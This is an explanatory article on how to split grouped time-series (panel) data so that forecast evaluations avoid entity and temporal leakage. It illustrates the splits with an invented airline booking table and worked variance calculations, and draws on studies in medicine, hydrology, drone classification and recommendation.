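# Splitting grouped time series by entity to prevent leakage in forecast evaluation

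## What are grouped time series, and what does leakage mean?

A grouped time series, which economists call a panel, is a dataset with repeated observations over time for each of many entities, such as weekly sales for every shop in a chain or yearly income for every county in a country. People usually want to estimate how well a forecasting model will do before they rely on it. They set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score its forecasts on the part they set aside. The estimate depends heavily on how they divide the data. If both parts contain observations of the same shop, a model can score well by using patterns specific to that shop, and the score then overstates how well the model will do on a shop that has yet to open.

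Forecasters also use the term in a narrower sense. In *10.2 Grouped time series*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, it means series that add up along several attributes with no single natural order. For example, a bicycle maker's sales add up both by product type and by region. The problem of splitting data for a test arises for any panel, whether or not its series add up.

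### An airline's booking table

Suppose an airline records how many seats it has sold on flights that have not yet left. The table below shows invented figures for six flights on three routes, recorded on three dates in April.

| Row | Route | Flight number | Take-off | Recorded on | Seats sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London–Rome | 123 | 4 May | 6 April | 52 |
| 2 | London–Rome | 123 | 4 May | 20 April | 97 |
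| 3 | London–Rome | 123 | 4 May | 27 April | 121 |
| 4 | London–Rome | 123 | 5 May | 6 April | 47 |
| 5 | London–Rome | 123 | 5 May | 20 April | 90 |
| 6 | London–Rome | 123 | 5 May | 27 April | 116 |
| 7 | London–Oslo | 310 | 4 May | 6 April | 30 |
| 8 | London–Oslo | 310 | 4 May | 20 April | 58 |
| 9 | London–Oslo | 310 | 4 May | 27 April | 70 |
| 10 | London–Oslo | 314 | 4 May | 6 April | 22 |
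| 11 | London–Oslo | 314 | 4 May | 20 April | 50 |
| 12 | London–Oslo | 314 | 4 May | 27 April | 63 |
| 13 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 4 May | 6 April | 61 |
| 14 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 4 May | 20 April | 84 |
| 15 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 4 May | 27 April | 94 |
| 16 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 5 May | 6 April | 58 |
| 17 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 5 May | 20 April | 82 |
| 18 | Madrid–Lisbon | 560 | 5 May | 27 April | 95 |

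A *departure* is one flight on one date, such as flight 123 on 4 May. A *flight number* is a recurring service with many departures; for example, flight 123 leaves again on 5 May. A *route* is an origin and a destination, and more than one flight number can serve it; for example, flights 310 and 314 both serve London–Oslo.

An *entity* is the thing whose observations form one series. Here each departure is an entity, so the table has six. A *row* is one observation of one entity at one time, and each departure has three rows. The analyst chooses the entity. For example, if the airline added up its sales by route, the route would be the entity and the table would have three longer series.

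### Training, testing and scoring

The *training data* are the rows an analyst uses to fit the model. The *validation data* are separate rows she uses to choose between candidate models or settings. The *test data* are the rows she uses for the final score. When she chooses among many candidates, the winner's validation score is partly due to luck, so only rows she didn't use to fit or choose the model can give a fair estimate of its performance.

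*Cross-validation* makes better use of a small dataset. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, trains the model on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring. The economists Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024) point out in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* that most easy-to-use software assigns rows to folds at random without drawing attention to it. On a panel, random assignment spreads the rows of one entity over several folds.

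A forecasting model can also use data it was not trained on. *Context* means the past values of a series that a model receives when it makes a forecast. For example, on 27 April the airline might give a trained model the figures 52, 97 and 121 and ask how many seats flight 123 will have sold by take-off on 4 May. Those figures affect the forecast but do not change the model. An entity can therefore supply context even if it is absent from the training data.

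Models also differ in how many series they cover. A *local* model covers one series, so an airline with 5,000 departures on sale would fit 5,000 models. A *global* model covers all the series, so the airline would fit one model to the rows of every departure. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that, in their formal setting, local and global methods can in principle produce the same forecasts for a set of series, even if the series are not similar. They also show that the complexity of the local approach grows with the number of series while that of a global model stays constant, so the global model can be more elaborate. Entity overlap matters mainly for global models, because a local model is trained on only one series and the airline has no local model for a flight it has not yet put on sale.

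Three scores recur in the literature on this subject.

- **AUC** is for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a flight sells out: it is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **R-squared** is for quantities: it is the share of the variation in the outcome for which the forecasts account, and on test data it can fall below zero if the forecasts are worse than simply predicting the average.
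- **MASE**, the mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), is a forecast's mean absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast, typically one that repeats the last known value; lower is better.

### What counts as leakage

In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman and colleagues (2012) define leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the quantity to predict) "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". They had seen it in industry projects and public competitions. One of their cases is a 2011 contest to predict links in an anonymous social network, which a team won partly by working out who the users were.

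The key word in this definition is "legitimately", and what is legitimate depends on what the model is for. Kaufman and colleagues therefore start by stating the modelling goal explicitly. The rule is fairly concrete in forecasting, where leakage means training or evaluating a model with information that will not be available when the real forecast is made.

Some leakage comes from a column in the table. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. In the airline's table, a column with the number of passengers who eventually boarded would also cause leakage. An analyst can find such columns by checking when each input becomes known.

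Leakage through the rows is harder to notice, because every column may be perfectly proper. It takes two forms.

*Entity leakage* occurs when the same entity, or a near copy of it, is in both the training and the test data. It is also called group, subject or cross-sectional leakage. Suppose the airline plans to open a London–Athens route and wants to know how well its model will forecast sales there. It tests the model on some rows of flight 123 on 4 May while other rows of that departure are in the training data. The model may do well because it has already fitted that departure's sales level, but it will have no London–Athens sales to fit before the route opens. A near copy can have the same effect. Flight 123 on 5 May sells much like flight 123 on 4 May, and Cerqua and colleagues make the same point about neighbouring counties, whose economies often move together.

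*Temporal leakage* occurs when information from the forecast period or later enters training. For example, a model scored on 20 April may have been trained on figures from 27 April, which no real forecaster would have had. Later rows can leak information even if they belong to a different departure. If a fare sale in the last week of April lifted bookings everywhere, rows from any route would reveal it. Revisions can also cause leakage, though less obviously. Statistical offices correct old figures, so, as Cerqua and colleagues note, a finished dataset may contain numbers that nobody had at the time. An airline would have the same problem if its system removed cancelled bookings from earlier counts.

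### Four ways to split the same table

The next table marks the 18 rows in four ways. Each cell gives the marks for one departure's three rows, in the order 6 April, 20 April, 27 April.

| Departure | Row split | Time split | Entity split | Entity-and-time split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 on 4 May | train, test, train | train, train, test | train, train, train | train, train, unused |
| 123 on 5 May | train, train, test | train, train, test | test, test, test | context, context, test |
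| 310 on 4 May | test, train, train | train, train, test | train, train, train | train, train, unused |
| 314 on 4 May | train, train, train | train, train, test | test, test, test | context, context, test |
| 560 on 4 May | train, test, test | train, train, test | train, train, train | train, train, unused |
| 560 on 5 May | test, train, train | train, train, test | train, train, train | train, train, unused |

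A **row split** assigns rows to training or test at random, whatever their entity or date. In this draw, five of the six departures and all three dates are on both sides. In row 2, the model must predict how many seats flight 123 had sold by 20 April. The training data include the same departure's figures for 6 April (52) and 27 April (121), and a straight line between them gives 98, one more than the actual 97. Nobody could have drawn that line on 20 April, because the 27 April figure was not yet known. Cerqua and colleagues give a similar example with 20 counties over seven years, in which a random split puts one county in the training data for every year except the fifth and then tests the model on the fifth. They consider a row split of panel data wrong whatever the purpose, because it allows both entity and temporal leakage.

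A **time split** trains on earlier rows and tests on later ones. Here, rows up to 20 April are the training data and rows from 27 April are the test data. Every departure appears in both sets, although the dates don't overlap.

An **entity split** puts all of an entity's data in either the training set or the test set. In the table, flight 123 on 5 May and flight 314 on 4 May are in the test set, and the other four departures are in the training set. The two sets share no departures but cover the same dates, so the model can learn the effect of a late-April fare sale from the training departures and use it to predict the test departures. Cerqua and colleagues call this trend leakage. The training set also includes flight 123 on 4 May, which is nearly identical to the same flight on 5 May in the test set. Cerqua and colleagues also describe a stricter variant that keeps larger groups together,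 such as all the counties in a state. For the airline, this would mean keeping all departures on a route together.

An **entity-and-time split** trains on the past of some entities and tests on the future of others, so no departure or date appears in both the training and test sets. Of 18 rows, only eight train the model and two test it. Four more can serve as context for the two test departures, and four go unused. Cerqua and colleagues mention this combination only in a footnote. They acknowledge that it can prevent both kinds of leakage, but warn that it may be too restrictive for some research goals and may lead to poor predictive performance.

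The same four choices come up again when an analyst cuts the training data into folds for cross-validation.

Researchers define leakage differently, which can mislead readers. Cerqua and colleagues say that a time split suffers from cross-sectional leakage because all the counties are on both sides, but that this does no harm if the aim is to forecast those same counties. Under the definition that Kaufman and colleagues give, that case would not be leakage. For example, an airline that forecasts the remaining sales of flights already on sale has their earlier bookings and may use them. Under either definition, the right split depends on which forecasts the airline means to make.

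### How the concern arose

In an early and often-cited case, *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that a neural network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. The dataset had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, or about 3.6 images per patient on average. Each patient is an entity, and each image is a row.

The first version of the paper, dated 14 November 2017, randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation. Two days later a reader, Nick Roberts, asked on Twitter whether the network could memorize patients' anatomy, since the same patients were in both sets. With this split, if a patient has four images and one is in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

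A later version of the paper splits by patient. For the pneumonia test, it has 28,744 patients in the training set, 1,672 in validation and 389 in the test set, with no patient in more than one set. Roberts had found that the earlier split made it possible for the network to memorize patients, which was reason enough to change the split. But the overlap alone doesn't show how much the network gained from it, so people go too far when they retell the episode, as they often do, as proof that the network had memorized its patients.

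Six years later Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, surveyed leakage across the sciences. They gathered 22 papers from 17 fields, each of which had reported such errors in its own field. Together these covered 294 affected papers. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews had read the papers without checking the code. Their taxonomy has eight types of leakage, including duplicate records and selecting input variables using the full dataset, so the figure does not count entity leakage alone. They also reanalyzed studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Once they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

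Their taxonomy lists temporal leakage and overlap between training and test samples as separate types. As an example of overlap, they cite a study of tissue images in which different observations of the same patient were split between the training and test sets, although the study's claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients. They do not count dependence between training and test data as leakage if a study's claim concerns cases that depend on the training data in the same way.

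## How does a model gain from having seen the same entity?

Entities differ in lasting ways. A busy route sells more tickets than a quiet one on most days, so a forecaster with a route's past sales can predict its next day's sales better than one with figures only for other routes.

### The gain in a simple model

Suppose the airline forecasts daily ticket sales by route, so that the route is the entity and one day's sales are a row. Each figure is the sum of three parts:

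sales = mean + entity effect + noise

The airline knows that the mean across all routes is 20 tickets a day. The entity effect is a route's lasting difference from that mean, and it has variance T = 9 across routes. The noise is unrelated from one day to the next and has variance S = 4. A route's long-run average therefore typically differs from the overall mean by about 3 tickets a day, and its daily sales typically differ from its own long-run average by about 2 tickets.

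If the training data contain no rows from a route, the best forecast for that route is the mean. The error is then the entity effect plus the noise, so its variance is S + T = 13 and the root mean squared error is √13 ≈ 3.61 tickets.

Now suppose the training data contain n rows of the route. The average of those rows, minus 20, is an estimate of the entity effect, but it also contains leftover noise with variance S/n. The best forecast therefore adds only part of that difference to the mean:

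fraction = nT / (nT + S)

This fraction minimises the expected squared error. It leaves a variance of TS/(S + nT) in the entity effect, and the noise on the day itself adds S:

error variance = S + TS/(S + nT)

With nine rows the fraction is 81/85, or 0.95. If the route averaged 25 tickets on those nine days, the forecast is 24.8. The error variance is 4 + 36/85 = 4.42, and the root mean squared error is 2.10 instead of 3.61. Most of the gain comes from the first few rows. One row lowers the error to 2.60, and three lower it to 2.27. The error can't fall below 2, the standard deviation of the noise, however many rows there are.

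The fraction is a standard result in econometrics. Baltagi and Liu (2020), in *Forecasting with Unbalanced Panel Data*, derive it for panels where some entities have more rows than others and the forecast also depends on other inputs. The resulting forecast is the best among those that are linear in the data. They treat T and S as known, but an airline would have to estimate them, which adds some error.

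The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that comes from lasting differences between entities:

T / (T + S) = 9/13 = 0.69

It is also the correlation between two rows of the same entity and, in this model, the highest R-squared a forecaster can reach only by recognising the entity. With nine training rows, a forecast that uses only the route's own average has an R-squared of 0.66. For a new route, the same method has an R-squared of zero.

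Useful inputs shrink the gap. Suppose the distance between two cities and their populations account for 5 of the 9 units of variance between routes, and do so for new routes too. T then falls to 4. The error is 2.83 for a new route and still 2.10 for a route with nine training rows, so the gap is about half what it was. The gap therefore depends on the intraclass correlation of what the inputs leave unexplained. If the inputs explain the differences between entities, a model may gain little from memorising the entities, even when those differences are large.

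### What the forecaster has in hand

After a new route's first day of sales, the airline can give the model that day's sales as context. The best forecast is then 20 + 0.69 × (first day's sales − 20). The airline can get the numbers in this rule (the mean, T and S) from other routes, so it doesn't need to retrain the model. The error falls from 3.61 to 2.60, the same as if that row had been in the training data.

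The gap between new and familiar entities therefore depends on how much context the model receives. The table compares a new route with one that has nine other rows in the training data. The gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Past values given as context | Error, new route | Error, route with nine training rows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 2.10 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.09 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 0.19 |
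| 9 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 0.05 |

When a model receives nine past values, it hardly matters whether the route was in the training data, provided the model uses those values well. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of two series that have the same recent values but differ further back. Separate local models can forecast them differently, while a global model that receives only the recent values must give both the same forecast. A global model may therefore need a longer context than a local one to forecast as well.

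Recent values are more useful than old ones if the noise carries over from day to day. Baltagi and Liu also show that if a share r of the noise carries over each day and there is no entity effect, the best forecast h days ahead corrects for r^h times the latest error. With r = 0.6, that is 60% of the latest error one day ahead and 8% five days ahead. A row split can let a model train on the days either side of a test row, which gives it much more information than a forecaster would have a month ahead.

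The gain can be legitimate. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, prove that ordinary cross-validation is unbiased when the held-out rows relate to the training rows in the same way as the real targets will. They criticise the common belief that correlated data always rule it out. In the simple model above, 2.10 is therefore the right figure for further days on the same routes, but not for a route that has not opened yet.

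### How the entity gets into the model

The calculation assumed a forecaster who deliberately averages each route's past sales. A machine-learning model can do much the same in several ways, some of them easy to overlook.

The simplest input that lets a model recognize an entity is an identifier, such as a column with the route's name. A linear model can fit one coefficient per route, which estimates the entity effect. A decision tree can split on the name, and a neural network can learn a short list of numbers for each route, called an embedding. A route outside the training data has no fitted coefficient or embedding, so the software uses a default.

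Removing an entity's name from the inputs may not stop a model from recognizing it, because constant or slowly changing features can together identify the entity, even when each is a reasonable input on its own. Suppose an airline has 5,000 departures and describes each by three features with 20 possible values each, such as aircraft type, distance band and take-off slot. That makes 8,000 combinations. If the values were spread evenly and independently, just over half of the departures would have a unique combination. A fourth feature with 20 values would raise that to 97%.

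Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz (2025), in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?*, trained neural networks to predict streamflow in 531 American river catchments from the weather and from fixed attributes such as elevation and soil type. Most of the benefit of the attributes disappeared on catchments outside the training data, so the researchers concluded that the networks mostly exploited the exact combination of fixed and changing inputs for catchments they had trained on. Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Better data or better architecture?*, cite experiments in which random numbers, which can help only by labelling the catchment, did as well as real attributes for catchments in the training data.

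Fixed features can, however, do more than identify an entity. A correction to a German groundwater study by Heudorfer et al. (2024) reports that features computed from the wells' own series carry more robust information for wells outside the training data. These features can be computed only for wells that have already been measured.

A fingerprint can also make forecasts for new routes worse. Suppose a new route's features happen to resemble those of a training route, and the model applies the training route's entity effect to it, although the two routes' effects are unrelated. The error has the usual variance of 13 for a new route, plus 8.58 from the misapplied correction. The root mean squared error is therefore 4.65, although a row split would still give an estimate of 2.10. The airline would do better to forecast 20 for every new route, which gives an error of 3.61.

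Rabinowicz and Rosset give a general expression for this kind of bias. For squared error, it is twice the extra covariance between forecast and outcome that exists in the test but not in real use. Here the covariance is 8.58 in the row split and zero for the new route, and the two error variances differ by twice 8.58, as the expression predicts. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the expression to other scores, including the usual ones for yes-or-no outcomes.

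A third channel is the average of the target for each entity. Analysts often replace a route's name with its average sales, because one number is easier to handle than thousands of names. If they compute the average over all rows, it includes the test rows. In the booking table of the previous section, flight 123 on 4 May had sold 52, 97 and 121 seats on the three recording dates, an average of 90. Anyone with that average and the two training figures can recover the test figure, since 3 × 90 − 52 − 121 = 97.

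A model can benefit without doing this arithmetic. In the simple model, forecasting each day by a three-day average that includes that day gives a root mean squared error of 1.63, which is below the noise level of 2 that no real forecast could beat. Holding out whole entities doesn't fix this, because a held-out route's average still contains the sales that the model is supposed to predict.

Scaling can have the same effect. Many analysts subtract each series' mean and divide by its standard deviation before training, then reverse the operation to turn the model's output back into tickets. If they compute the mean over the whole series, including the test period, a model that outputs zero every day is forecasting the route's full average. *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024), a survey of leakage, describes the general problem as preprocessing training and test data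 together. The leak can be large when each route has its own mean. It is usually tiny when 1,000 routes of equal length share a single mean, because each route supplies only a thousandth of the data.

Overlapping windows are the last channel, and the easiest to create by accident. To train a model on a long series, analysts usually cut it into windows, each with some days as inputs and later days as the target. If each window starts one day after the previous one, a series of 100 days yields 71 windows of length 30, and neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 values. Apicella and colleagues note that overlapping frames contain identical stretches of the signal. If an analyst sends 80% of the windows to training at random, a test window with a neighbour on each side has a 96% chance of having at least one of them in training.

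The targets may also overlap. Suppose the first 23 days of each window are the inputs and the average of the last seven is the target. Neighbouring targets then share six of their seven days. A model that finds the neighbouring training window and copies its target has a root mean squared error of 0.40 tickets. Even a forecaster who knew the route's true level could not get below 0.76, because of the noise in a seven-day average. A time split also has this problem at its boundary if a training window runs past the cut-off date.

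### Effects that all entities share on one date

So far the noise on each route has been independent of every other route. In practice a fare sale, a strike or a spell of bad weather moves many routes on the same day. Yuval and Rosset use a model with an effect for each entity and another for each day, so that two rows are correlated if they share either. In the airline's case:

sales = mean + entity effect + date effect + noise

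Suppose the date effect has variance D = 3 and is unrelated from one date to the next, and the training data cover enough routes for the model to estimate the effect of every training date almost exactly. If a known route has nine training rows and the model receives no context, the four splits from the previous section give four different errors for the same airline.

| Split | Route in training? | Date in training? | Root mean squared error |
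|---|---|---|---|
| Row split | Yes | Yes | 2.10 |
| Time split | Yes | No | 2.72 |
| Entity split | No | Yes | 3.61 |
| Entity-and-time split | No | No | 4.00 |

The last line shows the error an airline should expect when it forecasts sales for a route it plans to open next month. An entity split gives 3.61 instead because of trend leakage, which means the model can learn from sales on other routes how good or bad the test dates were. Holding out more routes doesn't remove this leakage, because the remaining routes still cover the same dates.

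A model can pick up the date in the same ways as the entity. A date column works as an identifier, and average sales by date work like average sales by route. An input that has the same value for every route on a given day, such as the price of jet fuel, can identify the date, though it may also be a useful predictor, as an aircraft's size may be.

The date effect also matters to an airline that forecasts only its existing routes. In the table, a row split gives an error of 2.10 for known routes, but their error on a new date will be 2.72. Yuval and Rosset found this kind of bias in simulated counts for ten entities over five days. Ordinary cross-validation was biased when only the days were new, as well as when both the entities and the days were new.

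The date effect adds less when it persists from week to week. If a busy week tends to follow a busy week, a forecaster can estimate part of next week's effect from this week's sales, which narrows the gap between the entity split and the entity-and-time split. The gap doesn't narrow for a one-off strike, because earlier sales don't help the forecaster estimate its effect.

### When every row of an entity has the same answer

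The gain is largest when an entity's outcome never changes. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) studies such a case, in which software identifies a drone's model from its radio signals. The task is classification rather than forecasting. Researchers cut each of a few long recordings into many short segments, and every segment of a recording has the same label. The label therefore has no noise within a recording, and its intraclass correlation is 1. A classifier that recognises the recording can label every segment correctly, whereas a model that recognises a route still cannot predict the daily noise.

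Shulman defines optimism as the true error rate on new recordings minus the cross-validation error rate. If segments of one recording are in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can tell recordings apart, the cross-validation error is close to zero. The optimism then roughly equals the true error, which Shulman approximates by the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on new recordings. Leakage therefore inflates accuracy most on hard tasks. If the best possible classifier is right 65% of the time, a leaky test can add about 35 percentage points, but if it is right 98% of the time, the test can add only about two.

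To assess how easily a classifier can tell recordings apart, Shulman uses Thomas Cover's theorem on when a flat boundary can separate labelled points. Of the simulation's 20 features, one differs between the two drone types and the other 19 reflect only the conditions of each recording. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary in those 19 features can always separate the recordings by label when there are up to nine per type. The chance that it can is about 86% with 16 per type, 50% with 19, and close to zero with 32. This limit does not apply to more flexible models. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, still scored 97% on the leaky split with 32 recordings per type.

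The simulation also varied how strongly each recording's conditions marked its segments. With eight recordings per type and no such marking, the random forest's accuracy was 63% under a random split of segments and 62% with whole recordings held out. Accuracy was 90% and 57% with moderate marking, and 100% and 50% (chance) with strong marking.

The last gap is 50 points, more than the 35 that the approximation would give, for the same reason as with the airline that borrowed the wrong route's effect. The classifier had learned to recognise recordings instead of drones, so it did worse on new recordings than the best possible classifier would have.

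Shulman then tested the public dataset DroneRF, using four recordings of each of two drone models. The measure was macro-F1, which scores the classifier on each class by how many cases it finds and how many of its identifications are correct, then averages those scores. Macro-F1 was 0.74 with segments split at random and 0.46 with whole recordings held out, where chance is about 0.5.

Each recording consists of two files, made at the same time by receivers tuned to different halves of the radio band. Keeping all segments of a file on the same side of the split lowered the score from 0.739 to 0.527. Keeping both files of a recording together lowered it only slightly further, to 0.524. Nearly all of the inflation therefore came from having segments of the same file on both sides of the split.

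The held-out score is much less certain than the direction of the change. It was 0.46 in the main test and 0.52 in the comparison, and both scores come from only eight recordings. Holding out one recording also leaves its class outnumbered four to three in training, which can push a weak classifier's score below chance.

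## When should whole entities be held out, and when should time be?

A common rule in machine learning is to hold out whole entities whenever a dataset has several rows for each. Forecasters have long split by date instead, keeping every series in the training data. The airline in the previous section got an error of 3.61 tickets from an entity split and 2.72 from a time split of the same data, so the two splits can't both give the right error estimate for the same forecast.

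### The case for always holding out entities

The main argument is caution. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, a review of how to test models on clustered, spatial and changing data, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) note that a score that is too good generally does more harm than one that is too poor. For example, an airline keeps some slack in its plans if it expects large errors, but not if it wrongly expects small ones.

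Shops open and products launch, so a model that stays in use for long will probably have to forecast for entities that weren't in its training data. Holding out whole entities is also an easy rule to enforce, because a reviewer can compare the training and test lists of names without knowing what the model is for.

However, an entity split can also make a model look better than it is. In the airline model, trend leakage keeps the split's error estimate at 3.61 however large the date effect is. If strikes and storms raised the variance of that effect from 3 to 12, the true error for existing routes on a future date would be 4.05.

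The rule also has a drawback when the date effect is small. If the test withholds the past sales of existing routes, the airline could reject a model that learns each route's usual sales level, even though it needs such a model to forecast those routes.

### Two purposes, two splits

Cerqua and colleagues (*Oxford Bulletin of Economics and Statistics*, June 2026) choose the split according to which of two purposes the prediction serves.

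In *cross-sectional prediction*, the outcome is available for some units and the analyst wants to estimate it for the rest. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2025), in *Machine Learning Meets Panel Data*, a summary for practitioners, give the example of estimating GDP per capita when only some regions have reliable figures. This task calls for an entity split, because the model will have no GDP figures for the regions it has to estimate. The training and test sets can cover the same years, because in the real task the analyst also has other regions' figures for the year being estimated.

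Regions that lack data are rarely a random sample, so a model may do worse on them than on any region the analyst can test. Cerqua and colleagues describe a stricter variant that holds out whole states. This removes near copies from the training data, but the held-out states still have data and may differ from places that have none.

In *sequential forecasting*, the analyst has past outcomes for every unit and wants to predict future ones. For example, a government may want to know which counties' incomes will fall next year. This requires a time split, which puts every county in both the training and the test data. Cerqua and colleagues accept this overlap because the government will forecast those same counties and will already have their records.

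A row split suits neither purpose. It lets the model train on other years' GDP for a region that is supposed to have no GDP data, and it lets a forecasting model train on figures from after the forecast date.

The inputs an analyst can use also depend on the purpose. A region's 2014 unemployment rate can be used to estimate its missing income for 2014, but not to forecast that income a year ahead. A time split won't reveal this mistake, because the unemployment rate is in the same row as the income being forecast.

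Cerqua and colleagues say that splitting on both dimensions may be too strict for some goals. Suppose an analyst holds out a fifth of the entities and the last fifth of the dates. Splitting by entity or time alone would leave 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. Splitting by both leaves 64% for training and 4% for testing. The held-out entities' earlier rows (16%) can serve only as context, and the training entities' later rows (16%) go unused. With less data, the model is weaker and the test is noisier. For a government that forecasts counties already in its training data, the combined split also tests a harder task than the real one.

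The combined split can still be appropriate for an analyst who needs predictions for new entities on future dates. Cerqua and colleagues describe two purposes, and neither includes that case.

### Known or new entity, past or future date

Whether to hold out entities or time depends on whether the real task involves forecasting for entities in the training data and for dates within the training period.

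| Entity | Date | Example | Matching split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Past | Fill in readings that a weather station missed on scattered days | Row split |
| New | Past | Estimate GDP per capita for regions without reliable figures | Entity split |
| Known | Future | Forecast which counties' incomes will fall next year | Time split |
| New | Future | Forecast sales of a product before its launch | Entity-and-time split |

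A row split of panel data can be valid for filling in a weather station's missing readings, which is reconstruction rather than forecasting. If the station lost readings on random days, the analyst has the days before and after each gap, and a row split reproduces that. If the station was down for a month, she should hold out whole months. Reconstruction is therefore an exception to the view of Cerqua and colleagues that row splits of panel data are always wrong, though their objection stands for forecasts.

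Most forecasts concern the future, so the usual choice is between a time split and an entity-and-time split. An entity split alone is enough to evaluate such forecasts only if dates matter little.

### What separate scores reveal

An analyst can also score each combination of known or new entities and past or future periods separately. *INTENT* (Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues, 2026) does this in a public benchmark for models that predict a customer's next action, such as the next product bought, with users as the entities. It also separates cases by whether the user's next item was in the training data. This gives seven cells instead of eight, because the test for known users in the past reuses training events and so has no unseen items.

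The benchmark uses five datasets of shopping and video viewing. Kvist and colleagues hold out 10% of users and set each dataset's cutoff date so that about 80% of all rows go into training, a rule they fixed before scoring any model. They also require at least 1,000 users in a cell before they rank models on it. Two datasets have fewer than that for new users who chose new items before the cutoff, and one of them has only 75.

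A single cutoff date for all users keeps the training data earlier than the test data. Kvist and colleagues cite a finding that 77% of recent papers on this kind of recommendation instead hold out each user's last few actions. Users stop at different times, so some training events then happen after some of the test events.

One of the models, SASRec, is a neural network that reads a user's last 50 events. After the cutoff, its score for new users was within 4% of its score for known users on every dataset. But for new users choosing familiar items, its score was 25% to 68% lower after the cutoff than before it. An analyst who held out users but ignored dates would have badly overestimated how well SASRec would do in later months.

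This doesn't show that new entities are generally easy. None of the models has parameters for individual users, and each new user arrives with earlier events as context. Kvist and colleagues therefore say their results don't test the difference between known and new users. In the airline example, too, context closed most of the gap between new and known routes.

Much of the loss over time came from users' behaviour becoming harder to predict from their history. A rule that predicts the user's previous item has no parameters to fit, yet it lost 21% to 64% of its score across the cutoff on three datasets. These losses aren't directly comparable because the test period ranges from two days to 377, depending on the dataset.

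The best model for familiar items was not the best for new ones. SASRec led on all five datasets when known users chose familiar items after the cutoff, but it scored zero on new items because it can rank only items from its training data. For new items, repeating the user's last item worked best on four datasets. This rule can predict a new item correctly if the user has already chosen it earlier in the test period. On the fifth dataset, a version of SASRec that uses item descriptions did best. An average over all seven cells would have hidden this difference.

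### The dispute over patients and records

Medical researchers argued over the same choice in 2017. Their datasets often hold many sensor records per patient, so the patient is the entity and each record is a row. They call splitting by row "record-wise" and splitting by entity "subject-wise".

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes diagnosis from prognosis. A diagnostic model will be used on new patients, so the test should hold out whole patients. A prognostic model may be used to track one patient over time, in which case the test should hold out that patient's later records.

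They illustrate the danger with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, so with whole people held out, the model misclassifies the slow healthy person and the fast patient, and its accuracy is about 50%. With ten records per person and a split by row, the model learns that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and its accuracy is 100%.

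Saeb and colleagues then trained a model on real phone-sensor data from 30 people to recognise whether they were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or climbing up or down stairs. Under a row split, the error was 2% even with data from only two people. Under an entity split, it was 27% with two people and 9% with 30, and it levelled off at around 7% when each round of training included more of the 30 people.

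These figures don't reveal the true error, so they also ran a simulation in which they could measure it. They built each feature of each record as a weighted sum:

feature = 0.5 × disease + b × person effect + c × record noise + 0.1 × general noise

Disease is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The person effect is the same in all of a person's records, and the record noise is new for each record, so b² and c² correspond to T and S in the airline model. Saeb and colleagues varied b and c from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32, with 100 records per person. They trained random forests to tell patients' records from those of healthy people, and measured the true error on ten more people.

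With few people, a larger person effect sharply raised the error measured under an entity split but not under a row split, where nearly everyone was already in the training data. The entity split's estimate was closer to the true error, while the row split's was far too low. As the number of people grew, each one became harder for the model to identify, so the gap narrowed, but it didn't close.

Of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, 28 used row splits. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with row splits and 13% with entity splits. These papers studied different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference.

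*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little et al., 2017) contains responses from two reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team.

Little argues that an entity split can also give a misleading error estimate. Suppose each record comes from a person picked at random from a fixed group, and records from one person are otherwise independent of each other. A row split then gives training and test sets with the same distribution, but an entity split leaves the held-out person's distribution out of the training data. The model may underfit, and the estimated error may be too high. Little supports this with speech data from people with Parkinson's disease. For one feature, every person's values differed significantly from everyone else's, yet the average correlation between successive values from the same person was only 0.06.

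He adds that no split removes confounding from a dataset. If the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of disease, and holding out whole people won't reveal this. Readers may even trust the result more because the researchers followed the approved procedure. He suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected difference as a sign that the model may be recognising people.

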